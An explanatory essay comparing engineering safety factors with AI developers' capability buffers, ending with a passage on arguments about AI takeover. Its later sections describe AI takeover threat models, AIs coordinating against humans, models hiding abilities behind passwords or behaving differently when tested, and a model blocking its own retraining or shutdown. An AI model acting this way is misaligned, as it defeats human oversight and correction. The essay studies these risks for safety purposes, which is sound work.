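# Safety margins in engineering and in arguments about AI safety

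## How engineers set safety margins in bridges, aircraft and nuclear reactors

Engineers build structures stronger than their calculations require, because loads and materials vary and the theories behind the calculations may be wrong. The factor of safety measures that extra strength. Two arguments about artificial intelligence use the same idea. One involves a buffer between a model's test results and the level of ability its developer regards as dangerous. The other is that aligning very powerful AI (getting it to pursue what its makers intend) requires unusually wide margins because nobody can repeat the first critical attempt.

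A factor of safety is the load a structure can bear divided by the load its designers expect it to meet. If a beam breaks at 300 kilonewtons (roughly the weight of 30 tonnes) and its designers expect at most 150, the factor is 2. Some safety reserves are an added amount rather than a ratio, such as the minimum distance that controllers keep between aircraft in flight. *Principles of engineering safety* (Möller and Hansson, 2008) collects 24 principles from the safety literature and sorts them into four groups: safety reserves, inherently safe design, designs that fail safely, and procedural safeguards.

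*Safe Design* (Hansson, 2006) gives the standard list of reasons for the extra strength: loads higher than the designer foresaw, material worse than foreseen, an imperfect theory of how the part fails, unknown failure mechanisms, and human error. Engineers can measure how loads and materials vary around an average, which can help with the first two. The other three are mistakes in the theory or in its use, and Hansson points out that it is hard to see how a calculation could include a correction for the chance that it is wrong. The factor of safety is a single number that has to cover both the measurable variation and these mistakes.

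Engineers used safety factors well before any theory could justify a particular value. Hansson traces the term to an 1858 manual by the Scottish engineer W. J. M. Rankine, and reports that the German railway engineer A. Wöhler recommended a factor of 2 for tension in the 1860s. These were rules of thumb, based on which structures had stood and which had fallen. After the cast-iron Dee Bridge at Chester gave way under a train in 1847, for instance, a royal commission investigated the use of iron in railway structures. Early aviators took a similar approach. Muller and Schmid (1978), in *Factor of Safety*, quote a 1900 letter in which Wilbur Wright told his father that the new machine would hold about five times his own weight.

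### Separate factors for load and strength

A single overall factor treats every uncertainty alike. That is wasteful, because a designer usually knows the weight of a concrete floor quite well and knows much less about what people will put on it over fifty years. During the twentieth century, design codes began to split the factor up. The designer multiplies each kind of load by its own number, greater than one, and multiplies the calculated strength by a number below one. A common check for steel buildings in the United States is:

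1.2 × dead load + 1.6 × live load ≤ 0.9 × strength

Dead load is the permanent weight of the structure, and live load is the people, furniture and goods that come and go. Suppose each load is 100 kilonewtons. The left side comes to 120 + 160 = 280, so the member needs a strength of 280 ÷ 0.9, or 311 kilonewtons. The actual load is 200 kilonewtons, so the overall safety factor is 1.56. Bridge codes use the same formula with somewhat different numbers.

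The overall factor now depends on the mix of dead and live load. If the total stays at 200 but 150 of it is dead load, the required strength falls to 289, a factor of 1.44. With 150 of live load instead, it rises to 333, a factor of 1.67, because designers know less about live loads and add more steel to allow for them.

These numbers have a probabilistic basis. Vrouwenvelder (2014), in *Reliability based structural design*, describes the everyday method as a simplification of a fuller analysis that works with probabilities of failure. The blog post *Factors of safety* (2025) illustrates the idea with two bell curves, one for the possible loads and one for the possible strengths. The risk of failure depends on how much the curves overlap, so wider curves have to be further apart to keep the risk the same.

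The chance that a part fails depends on how widely its strength and load vary, as well as on its safety factor. Suppose a part has a mean strength of 150 and a mean load of 100, so the safety factor, measured between the means, is 1.5. If strength and load are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations of 15 and 10, the surplus of strength over load is also normally distributed, with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of √(15² + 10²), or about 18. The part fails when the surplus drops below zero, which is 2.77 standard deviations below the mean. The chance of this is about 1 in 360.

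If both standard deviations double, the factor of safety is still 1.5, but zero is now only 1.39 standard deviations below the mean margin, and the chance of failure is about 1 in 12. Getting back to 1 in 360 without reducing the scatter would require a mean strength of 200, a factor of 2. A smaller factor is enough when the load is more predictable. For example, a water tank's capacity limits how much water it can hold, so its maximum load is nearly certain.

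The engineering paper *Safety, Reliability and Structural Design* uses this kind of reasoning to argue that a single value of the safety factor has no engineering significance beyond marking the middle of a distribution, and that the probability of failure should replace it. Engineers have only partly adopted this approach. One reason is that when failure is very unlikely, its calculated probability depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curves' tails. If the standard deviations in the original example are halved, normal curves give a failure chance of about 1 in 70 million, while lognormal curves (a similar but lopsided shape) with the same means and standard deviations give about 1 in 210 million. With the original standard deviations, the same change in curve only moves the figure from 1 in 360 to about 1 in 490.

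Nobody has tested 70 million beams, so the data can't show which curve is right. Hansson calls this problem distribution arbitrariness and considers it a major reason why engineers still use safety factors. In *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, Doorn and Hansson (2011) conclude that the two methods complement each other, because probabilities are good for setting priorities and comparing safety measures, while safety factors deal with dangers to which nobody can assign a meaningful probability. That seems right, but it leaves open how large a factor should be for those dangers.

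### The 1.5 factor in aircraft

Aircraft designers face the same uncertainties but have much less room to add material. American rules for large airliners define the limit load as the greatest load expected in service and the ultimate load as 1.5 times the limit load. Under sections 25.303 and 25.305 of title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), the structure must carry the limit load without detrimental permanent deformation and hold the ultimate load for at least three seconds without failing. Both sections remained in the Code in July 2026. Section 25.307 lets a manufacturer rely on structural analysis only for kinds of structure on which experience has shown the method to be reliable.

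Aerospace engineers also use the term "margin of safety", and they mean something narrower by it than everyday speech does:

margin of safety = strength ÷ (factor of safety × limit load) − 1

If a part has a limit load of 100 and a required safety factor of 1.5, it must withstand a load of 150. If it fails at 165, its margin is 165 ÷ 150 − 1, or 0.10. A part with a margin of zero just meets the requirement and still has the full safety factor of 1.5. Kitplanes' *Stressing Structure* explains that each margin applies to one location on one part under one load condition, so an aircraft has many margins.

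Muller and Schmid reject the popular story that the 1.5 factor came from a 1930s aluminium alloy, which broke at about 1.5 times the stress that permanently bent it. Zipay, Modlin and Larsen also reject it in *The Ultimate Factor of Safety for Aircraft and Spacecraft*. The Air Corps had already applied 1.5 to tail loads in 1930, before it began using that alloy, and the aluminium then in use would have given a ratio of about 1.7.

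According to Muller and Schmid's history, American aircraft designers in the 1920s assumed a safety factor of 2, but nobody had checked it against how pilots flew. In 1924 James Doolittle pulled 7.8 g in a fighter with a design load of 8.5 g, so the actual factor was less than 1.1. Around 1930 engineers measured tail loads on another fighter, the PW-9, and found they were about two-thirds of the design values. One report assumed the factor should be 2 and concluded that design loads had to increase. Another used the same data, assumed a factor of 1.5, and took the result as support for 1.5.

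The Air Corps made the lower factor, 1.5, a formal requirement in March 1934. Aircraft were regularly flying to two-thirds of their ultimate load and returning undamaged, and F. R. Shanley of the Civil Aeronautics Administration noted that a factor of 1.5 imposed no penalty on existing designs. A. Epstein, who wrote the Air Corps' structural specification, later called the factor "an opinion of what was representative of service flight operations". Engineers had thus derived it from experience with aircraft that were already flying successfully.

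Engineers still disagree about what the safety factor covers. Zipay and colleagues, drawing on long experience at NASA, say it covers only three things: accidental loads above the limit, the extra bending those loads cause, and parts that are thinner than the analysis assumed but still within tolerance. They expressly exclude errors in analysis, scatter in material properties, poor design and manufacturing mistakes. These exclusions contradict much of Hansson's list. They also contradict the explanation that, by Epstein's account, kept the factor from being reduced in 1939, which said the factor covered inaccuracies in stress analysis.

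Part of the disagreement is about which problems the safety factor should cover. Aerospace engineers account for weak material separately, by designing to a strength that nearly all specimens exceed. For the strictest grade of data, they should have 95% confidence that at least 99% of specimens are stronger than the design value. They use inspection to catch defective parts and testing to catch faulty analysis. The spare strength from the safety factor can absorb any of these problems, but a designer who relies on it to cover a poor calculation leaves less for the loads the aircraft may meet in a storm. Zipay and colleagues also object to the practice, in spacecraft design, of using a factor of 2 to justify skipping structural tests. A high factor can't make up for a wrong understanding of how loads travel through the structure.

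Aircraft sometimes experience loads above their design limit. In 1966 a BOAC Boeing 707 broke up near Mount Fuji in turbulence well beyond its limit. In 1979 a TWA Boeing 727 rolled into a spiral dive and lost about 34,000 feet in 63 seconds. It was heavily damaged, but it landed and everyone survived.

A larger factor would cover more of these cases, but airliners don't use one because it would add weight. Using data from aluminium aircraft of 1930 to 1950, Zipay and colleagues estimate that cutting the factor from 1.5 to 1.4 saves about 4% of structural weight, and cutting it to 1.25 saves about 10.5%. By their formula, raising the factor from 1.5 to 2 would add about 19%, though this extends the formula beyond the cases they apply it to. NASA's spacecraft generally use 1.4. The agency compensated for the lower factor with other safeguards, including launch-day software updates that limit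 loads during ascent and flight restrictions that limit them during descent.

Manufacturers check the result by bending a full-size wing until it breaks. In January 1995 the Boeing 777's wings broke at 154% of limit load, according to Boeing's *Ultimate Load Test of 777 Wing, 1995*. Aviation Week reported that each wing had bent about 25 feet by then. By the formula, the margin was about +0.03.

The Airbus A380's test wing ruptured in Toulouse on 14 February 2006 (AviationPros, *Airbus Sees No Delay to A380 Service*, 2006). It had already carried limit load, but it broke at 1.45 times that load, according to FlightGlobal's *Airbus to reinforce part of A380 wing after March static test rupture*. The required ultimate load was 1.5 times limit load, so the margin was about −0.03. Airbus's head of engineering, Alain Garcia, admitted that after a weight-saving programme the calculations showed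 "no margin at ultimate load" (HeraldNet, *A380 wing tests*, 2006).

Airbus did not repeat the test. Noël Forgeard, co-chief executive of its parent company, told reporters that it "will not be redone", according to Flight International. Instead, engineers strengthened the wings already built and began a longer-term redesign of the components. Kingsley-Jones reported that the European Aviation Safety Agency approved this approach. According to an account that pilots reposted in the forum thread *A380 modification because of the test results*, the reinforcement weighed 30 kilograms. The agency certified the aircraft on 12 December 2006 (AIN, 2007).

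The final A380 wing never passed a destructive test, so there is some truth in the comment by a contributor to a safety researchers' mailing list, in *QF 32 and the Airbus A380*, that Airbus "got away with it". But the regulators had good reason to trust the repair calculations. AIN's *Airbus thinks it has overcome A380 structural test failure* (2006) pointed out that the Airbus model had predicted the breaking load of a very large wing to within about 3%. The repair was also a small change to a structure that engineers had just learned how to model from the failed test.

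### Design basis and conservatism in nuclear reactors

A nuclear plant has no single load to calculate a safety factor from, so its safety analysis starts from a design basis, the set of loads, events and accidents that the owner must show the plant can withstand. For water-cooled reactors in the United States, this includes a loss-of-coolant accident, in which a pipe breaks and the water that cools the core escapes. Emergency cooling must then keep the metal cladding around the fuel at or below 2,200°F (about 1,200°C), the limit cited in US Nuclear Regulatory Commission guidance. The owner demonstrates this with computer models, checked by experiments, rather than by breaking the main pipe of a working plant.

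The older way to run those models uses assumptions that overstate the danger, so that errors tend to fall on the safe side. Engineers call this conservatism. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Appendix K to Part 50*, the analyst assumes that the reactor had been running continuously at 1.02 times its licensed power before the accident. Appendix K also adds 20% to the 1971 standard values for the heat that radioactive decay keeps producing after shutdown.

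Some of these allowances serve a specific purpose. The extra 2% of power covers uncertainties such as instrument error, as NRC (1999) explained when companies were offering better devices for measuring flow. NRC's *Emergency Core Cooling System Evaluation Models* (2000) then let plant owners assume a smaller power margin, a very clear case of a margin shrinking because an uncertainty had shrunk.

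Most conservatism is hard to quantify. When an analyst stacks one pessimistic assumption on another, the result may be safe, but nobody can tell how safe. In one published comparison, a best-judgement calculation gave a peak cladding temperature 980°F (544°C) lower than an Appendix K model did at the same local power density. After years of further research, NRC (1988) described the Appendix K methods as highly conservative and changed the rule, effective 17 October 1988.

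Plant owners have since been able to either keep Appendix K or use a realistic model and add an explicit estimate of its uncertainty, a method known as best estimate plus uncertainty. Under section 50.46 of the Code of Federal Regulations, owners who choose the realistic model must compare it with experimental data and show "a high level of probability" that the reactor would stay within the limits. In its guidance, the NRC interprets that phrase as 95% or more. In *A More Realistic Uncertainty Analysis Approach for the LOCA Safety Criterion*, Kloos and Pointner (2016) state the test for cladding as a requirement that the peak temperature stay at or below 1,200°C with a probability of at least 95%, at a stated level of confidence.

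A simple statistical argument, which goes back to the mathematician Samuel Wilks in 1941, tells analysts how many computer runs they need:

- For each run, the analyst draws every uncertain input at random from its assumed range, so the runs are independent samples of the possible outcomes.
- Call T the temperature below which 95% of all possible outcomes fall. Any one run has a 0.95 chance of landing below T.
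- The chance that all 59 runs land below T is 0.95⁵⁹, or about 0.049.
- So the chance that at least one run lands above T is 1 − 0.049, or about 0.951. When that happens, the hottest run bounds at least 95% of outcomes.

An analyst needs 59 randomly sampled runs of a reactor simulation to have 95% confidence that the highest temperature among them bounds at least 95% of possible outcomes. With 58 runs, the confidence is just short of that, at 94.9%. If the hottest of the 59 runs stays under the temperature limit, the reactor meets the test. The method requires no assumption about the shape of the temperature distribution, and the number of runs doesn't grow with the number of uncertain inputs. Bounding 99% of outcomes with the same confidence takes 299 runs.

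The 95% describes the model's outcomes, so it applies to the reactor only as far as the model and the input ranges are accurate. If the program leaves out a physical process, all 59 runs leave it out. More runs will not help if the analyst has chosen the wrong accident.

The tsunami that struck Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant on 11 March 2011 was about 14 or 15 metres high, but the plant's owner had planned for about 6. The wave exceeded the plant's design basis, the conditions it was designed to withstand. Three reactor cores melted after the water flooded the backup power equipment needed to cool them.

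## Buffers between AI test results and capability thresholds

Nuclear engineers have to show that a plant can withstand its design basis, and large AI developers use a similar procedure for their models. They name capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they think a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. One example is the ability to give significant help to someone with basic scientific training who wants to make a biological weapon. Developers test their models to see how close they are to a threshold, and plan to act before the models reach it. The safety buffer is the gap between the test result that triggers action and the threshold.

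Developers need a buffer between test results and capability thresholds because models keep improving between tests. Tests also miss some of what a model can do with better prompting, tools or further training, a shortfall called the elicitation gap. Safeguards take time to build, so a developer that waits until a model reaches the threshold may have none ready.

### How large the buffer has to be

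Suppose a developer measures ability with a single score and sets the capability threshold at 100. The score doubles every six months, the developer tests every six months, and better elicitation would double any score. (All these numbers are invented.) A model that scores just below the alarm level passes its test. Just before the next test its score has doubled, and someone with better techniques could double it again. Its real ability may then be four times the alarm level, so the alarm has to sound at 25, a quarter of the threshold. In general:

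alarm level = threshold ÷ (elicitation factor × growth between tests)

growth between tests = 2^(time between tests ÷ doubling time)

If the score doubles every three months instead, it quadruples between tests, and the alarm level must be 100 ÷ (2 × 4) = 12.5, an eighth of the threshold. If the developer also needs three months to build safeguards and keeps training in the meantime, the score can grow for nine months, so the alarm level drops to about 18 with the slower growth and about 6 with the faster.

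The growth rate matters a lot here, and recent evidence suggests it has risen. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on tasks with well-specified goals. This matches the example's change from a six-month to a three-month doubling time.

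METR's estimate of the speed-up is rough. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a figure of 1.9 on the main benchmark, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and adds that METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. In the example, the alarm level would be about 20 with a speed-up of 1.3 and about 6 with a speed-up of 3, so uncertainty about growth alone changes it more than threefold. Including other developers' models lowered METR's benchmark figure to 1.4. METR offered one possible explanation, that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later improvement.

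Outsiders can't fully check the estimate either. METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence its evaluators found most informative. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). If growth keeps speeding up, a buffer based on last year's rate will be too small.

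### How much tests miss

The elicitation factor of 2 in the example may be too low. *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* (Davidson et al., 2023) reviewed techniques applied after a model's main training, such as connecting it to a web browser or having it produce several answers and pick the best. The paper expressed each improvement as the increase in training computation that would have had the same effect. Most were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase, and some to more than a twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning (a short round of further training) typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

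Those gains applied to particular benchmarks and to the models of the time. Developers have since made many of the techniques routine, so a careful test in 2026 should already include them. Any further gains would come from techniques that testers leave out or that nobody has invented yet. In October 2024, for example, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts, although it thought the risk of having substantially underestimated its models was low.

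In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter and colleagues trained models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to bring out the ability without the password. Better prompts were enough to do this on multiple-choice questions. On a code-writing task, only fine-tuning worked on the models that the researchers had made hardest to unlock. The models were artificial cases, but they show that prompting alone can leave a large ability undetected.

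Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that public models' abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. A model may also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that this may happen more often than the company believes.

### Anthropic's sixfold buffer and what replaced it

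Anthropic put a number on its buffer and later withdrew it. In version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) aimed for a sixfold buffer and committed to testing its models every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute. Effective compute is roughly the computation that training a model would have taken without any improvement in training techniques, so it counts better algorithms as well as more chips.

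A model that just passed one test could therefore grow fourfold before the next, which left a factor of 6 ÷ 4 = 1.5 for everything else. A single missed technique with a gain of the size Davidson and colleagues described would have exceeded that margin several times over. Anthropic partly addressed this by also promising to test with something close to its best elicitation techniques, so the 1.5 only had to cover what those techniques missed.

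The policy also covered alarms triggered too early. If a model triggered an alarm before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause training and investigate. If it found that the buffer was wider than sixfold and the model was not close to being dangerous, it would write new tests and update the policy before resuming training.

Anthropic removed the sixfold figure for the buffer from its policy in October 2024, about a year after adopting it. In the same month, it reported that its tests in one domain had not been explicitly designed to establish the buffer, and that it had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. It dropped the figure because, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the science of evaluation was not mature enough to predict precisely how large the buffer should be. Anthropic also lengthened the time between tests from three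 months to six, because the shorter interval had led its teams to test often at the expense of testing thoroughly. The change may well have produced better tests, but a longer interval also calls for a wider buffer, and the policy no longer gave a figure for its size.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (May 2025) required staff to show that a model was "sufficiently far below" each threshold. They had to leave headroom in case someone stole or modified the model in the months after testing, and to forecast informally how much its results would improve before the next round of tests. If they could not show this, the company would treat the model as having crossed the threshold. This rule partly serves as a buffer, although it sets no numerical margin, because safeguards start earlier when the tests are less certain.

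Anthropic took this precautionary approach the same month. It released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections against theft and misuse for weapons, although it had not yet determined whether the model needed them. It could do so because it had begun preparing the protections when its latest model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not require them (Anthropic, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025).

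According to Anthropic (2026), its models were in a "zone of ambiguity" by February 2026. They had clearly approached a threshold, but nobody could tell whether they had passed it. The models did well on most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results weren't strong evidence that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, and the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

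Anthropic rewrote the policy that month. The new version separates what the company will do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it has no numerical buffer. Version 3.4, effective from July 2026, includes a numerical threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic considers the threshold met if it observes or expects AI progress at double the earlier rate and automated research is a plausible cause of much of the increase. In Anthropic's example, effective compute grows ninefold in a year at the earlier rate, so double the rate would mean about 81-fold growth.

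In August 2026, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that METR, which had access to the private version of Anthropic's report, calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The threshold of 2 had no buffer in front of it, and the difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty in any such estimate. That difference would have been unimportant if an alarm had been set at 1.5, for example.

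METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) read the evidence as showing that Anthropic had already crossed it. On 10 November, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had published its view that its newest released model had not met the threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) points out that the two statements are compatible.

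METR calls this an early warning threshold, so serious harm may still be well beyond it, though nobody has measured how far. The words "or expect" in Anthropic's definition act as a kind of buffer because they let the company respond to a forecast. They are useful only if the forecasts are good, and Anthropic's record is mixed. The company disclosed in its filing that it had previously noticed such an acceleration only after it had happened, according to Ghosts in the Machine's *Anthropic* (2026).

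### Google, OpenAI and the European Code

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, uses the term "safety buffer" but doesn't give a figure for it. Under version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026), the company sets an alert threshold below each critical capability level. A model should trigger the alert if it might reach the critical level before the next full assessment, the same reasoning as in the worked example. Google may use expert opinion as well as test scores to set the threshold.

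Google can move the alert threshold in either direction. If models are improving too fast for the buffer, it may test more often or change the threshold. It may also update the threshold if a model triggers the alert but Google judges that the model is still far from the critical level and that the risk is acceptable. That is reasonable when new evidence shows the alert was too sensitive. It would be dangerous if the only evidence were that nothing had gone wrong so far, as with the damaged seals on space shuttle flights before the Challenger disaster.

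Google is less conservative about AI's ability to do machine-learning research. For most risks, it assumes that outsiders may work much harder than its own testers to draw out a dangerous ability. It doesn't expect any outside group to put significantly more effort than Google into using AI for this research, so here it may also rely on how much its models are speeding up its own work. This is a fair argument about the elicitation gap, since Google has strong commercial reasons to get the most out of its models. But it doesn't address growth in ability between tests, and Anthropic's experience suggests that a company can be slow to notice that AI is speeding up its work.

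OpenAI takes a similar approach in version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, from April 2025. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit, used this version in its November 2025 comparison of developers' safety policies. OpenAI chooses scores on automated tests that would indicate a model may have reached a capability threshold, and it can follow up with deeper investigation by experts. The framework sets no general figure for how far below the threshold those scores should be.

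The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, goes further in one respect, because it requires a safety margin for every serious risk that a developer identifies. Under Measure 4.1, the margin has to take account of three kinds of uncertainty:

- The source of the risk may change, for instance because the model improves after the assessment.
- The assessment may be wrong, for instance because testers failed to draw out the model's full ability or because similar assessments have been inaccurate in the past.
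- The safeguards may fail, for instance because users get round them.

The worked example covers only the first two. A developer that relies on a filter to make a capable model safe also needs an allowance for the filter failing, and a lower alarm level doesn't provide one. The Code requires the margin to be "appropriate" but gives no number. However, Measure 7.2 requires developers to explain in detail, in a report to the EU's AI Office, why the risks are acceptable and what margins they used. They must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold.

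Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* explains that developers can decline to sign the Code and show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the date from which the European Commission can enforce the underlying rules, including by demanding information or recalling a model.

### Compute thresholds as a coarse screen

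Lawmakers also use a much simpler measure, the amount of computation used to train a model. The EU's additional rules apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and California's SB 53, a 2025 law on advanced AI, uses 10²⁶. Developers can estimate this amount before training starts, when there is no model to test, so it is a good early screen for which models need closer attention. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) noted that the EU threshold captured every frontier model at the time.

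The screen becomes less reliable as algorithms improve. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the rate in Anthropic's illustration, a level of ability that takes 10²⁵ operations today would take about 1.1 × 10²⁴ in two years, well under the EU limit. Techniques applied after training have a similar effect. If a model is trained with 3 × 10²⁴ operations and an enhancement then improves it as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would, it performs like a model trained with 1.5 × 10²⁵ on the tasks concerned.

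Training figures also leave out the computation that a model uses when it runs. A user can let a model work longer on each problem, or run many copies at once, without changing its training total. The same total can therefore correspond to very different abilities in use.

The AI Act lets the European Commission amend the EU threshold, and SB 53 requires a state agency to review the law's definitions every year, starting by January 2027. Lowering a threshold to keep up with better algorithms would cover more models that pose little danger, so regulators would still need tests to identify the dangerous ones.

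### The cost of a wide buffer and the case for judgement

A wide buffer also has drawbacks. Suppose the developer in the worked example sets its alarm at an eighth of the threshold because it expects the score to double every three months. If the score actually doubles every six months and the tests miss nothing, the model reaches the alarm level 18 months before the threshold. The developer might spend that time holding back a useful product or running safeguards that nobody needs yet. When Anthropic introduced its stronger protections in May 2025, it expected moderate extra computing costs and acknowledged that its filters would sometimes block legitimate questions.

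Anthropic also argues that delay can make the world less safe, because if one developer pauses while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that paused loses its chance to do safety research on the most advanced models. The argument is serious, but it depends on what competitors would do, and it applies much more to pausing than to starting work on safeguards early.

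The developers argue for judgement over fixed numbers mostly on practical grounds. Tests go out of date quickly, and a threshold that depends on one test may miss a new danger or flag a harmless model. Nobody knows how to calculate the right buffer, so a precise figure can make it seem better understood than it is. Anthropic's experience supports this, since its staff could not design every test to establish the sixfold buffer.

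Judgement has weaknesses too. In February 2026 Anthropic acknowledged that ruling out one of its AI research thresholds required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". METR (2026) reviewed the company's report on research risks from that month and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. One objection was that Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that provided little evidence about the overall risk, because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions.

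A published number also lets people notice when a company falls short of it. Because Anthropic's policy had named a sixfold buffer, the company could report in 2024 that some of its tests didn't establish one. A vaguer standard, such as "sufficiently far below", is much harder to fail. The developers have good reasons not to fix one number for years, but they could still publish a current estimate for each model, with the growth rate, test interval and elicitation gap they assumed.

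## The argument that alignment cannot be retried and so needs wide margins

Anthropic could withdraw its sixfold buffer after a year because nothing had gone badly wrong in the meantime. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, argues that alignment will eventually allow no such second chance. He made the case in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* in 2022 and returned to it in 2026 in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*. (AGI and ASI stand for artificial general intelligence and artificial superintelligence.)

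The argument concerns the first critical try, the first time AI is in a position to disempower humanity if it tried, so that nobody could correct a failure of alignment. It has four premises:

1. At some point, AI will be able to disempower humanity if it tries.
2. If alignment fails then, the failure is permanent.
3. All earlier evidence comes from systems that could not have disempowered humanity. This is a distribution shift, a systematic difference between the conditions in which people test a system and those in which they use it.
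4. New engineering that nobody understands well usually fails at first.

Yudkowsky concludes that nobody should attempt to build superintelligence with anything like present methods and understanding, though one could instead conclude that AI developers need far wider safety margins than the builders of bridges and aircraft. He imagines asking an aerospace engineer to make a contagious virus that stops people ageing. The engineer would refuse, because science has no good theory of what such a virus would look like, and NASA's careful procedures only help once there is a design that ought to work.

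Yudkowsky would settle for much less than perfect safety. In *AGI Ruin*, he said he would accept a powerful, useful AI with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He also thought people could solve alignment if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries.

### Two space probes and a line of forts

NASA's Viking 1 lander worked on Mars for six years. Nobody could go there to repair it, so its engineers had built it to accept new software by radio. In November 1982 controllers sent an update to protect its ageing battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and the controllers never regained contact. Yudkowsky takes this to show that a clever way of fixing mistakes doesn't make it safe to make them, because a mistake can destroy the means of fixing it. The equivalent in AI would be a model that blocked its own retraining or shutdown.

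NASA lost contact with Mars Observer, an $813 million probe, in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. Yudkowsky says the most likely cause was that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve during the eleven-month flight, built up in the feed lines and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA had earlier probes to learn from, vacuum chambers for testing, an excellent knowledge of the physics and a good understanding of conditions in space. But no ground test had reproduced eleven months of slow leakage in zero gravity, and this distribution shift between testing and flight was fatal to the probe.

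The third example is the Maginot Line, the forts that France began building along its borders in 1929. French planners left a gap at the Ardennes forest because they expected a German army to need at least three days, and probably a week, to get through, which would give France time to send troops. In May 1940 the Germans came through before the French could respond, and France fell. Yudkowsky uses this example to answer people who say that alignment will involve many small tries. A country can lose many skirmishes and recover, but it may get only one try at the war. Similarly, a company can redesign a bad shoe several times, but it usually can't start again after running out of money.

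Commenters on the post raised two objections to the Maginot example. One, drawing on military historians, was that the forts did their job by pushing the German attack towards Belgium, where the French army would meet it in one decisive battle. France then lost that battle. Yudkowsky mentions that the French had ignored war games suggesting an attack through the Ardennes, so the planning was still poor. But the objection makes the Maginot Line a weak example of his point about designs that "failed under load".

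The more serious objection is that Germany also had only one try and its plan worked, so having a single try doesn't by itself make failure likely. The example is better at showing how an intelligent opponent adds to the risk. The German army looked for the weak point in the French defences, whereas the Mars spacecraft had no opponent looking for its weak valve.

### Whether AI could take over

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined the argument in *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* (2024). He ties the first critical try to a "decisive strategic advantage", which is roughly the ability to kill or disempower all humans. He distinguishes four kinds:

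| Kind of advantage | What a takeover requires | Prospects for avoiding it |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI agent acts, without help from other AIs | Possible, if the rest of the world stays strong enough relative to each AI |
| Coordination | Several AI agents act together | Harder, but people could rely less on AIs to restrain other AIs, and stop them from coordinating |
| Short-term correlation | Several AI agents seek power within a short period, without coordinating | Harder still, because cutting off communication between the AIs doesn't prevent it |
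| Long-term correlation | Several AI agents seek power over a long period, without coordinating | Easier than over a short period, because people have time to notice and correct each attempt |

Carlsmith thinks people should try to ensure that no single AI is ever able to take over. The obvious defence against a very capable AI is another one. For example, defending against a superintelligent hacker may take a superintelligent AI working on cybersecurity. But AIs that each protect people from the others could overpower humanity if they all worked together. Technologies that humans can check for themselves would help, as would monitoring how AIs communicate. Carlsmith still considers it likely that some group of AIs will eventually be able to overpower humanity if development continues unabated.

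AIs that never communicate could still act at about the same time. A war or natural disaster might improve the odds for all of them, or one AI might act first and others join in.

Yudkowsky doubts that using AIs to police each other would work, because he expects superintelligent AIs to reach a deal that leaves humans out. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, is more optimistic about much of the problem but largely accepts the first premise. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he wrote that powerful AI has a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity. He doubts that a single AI would quickly build overwhelming technology, as Yudkowsky describes, because he expects that slightly weaker AIs would already have transformed research or killed people in more ordinary ways.

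The first critical try may also be hard to recognise. Carlsmith points out that a takeover attempt's probability of success may rise gradually over a series of models. There may then be no clear capability threshold from which to measure a safety margin.

### Permanent failure and likely failure

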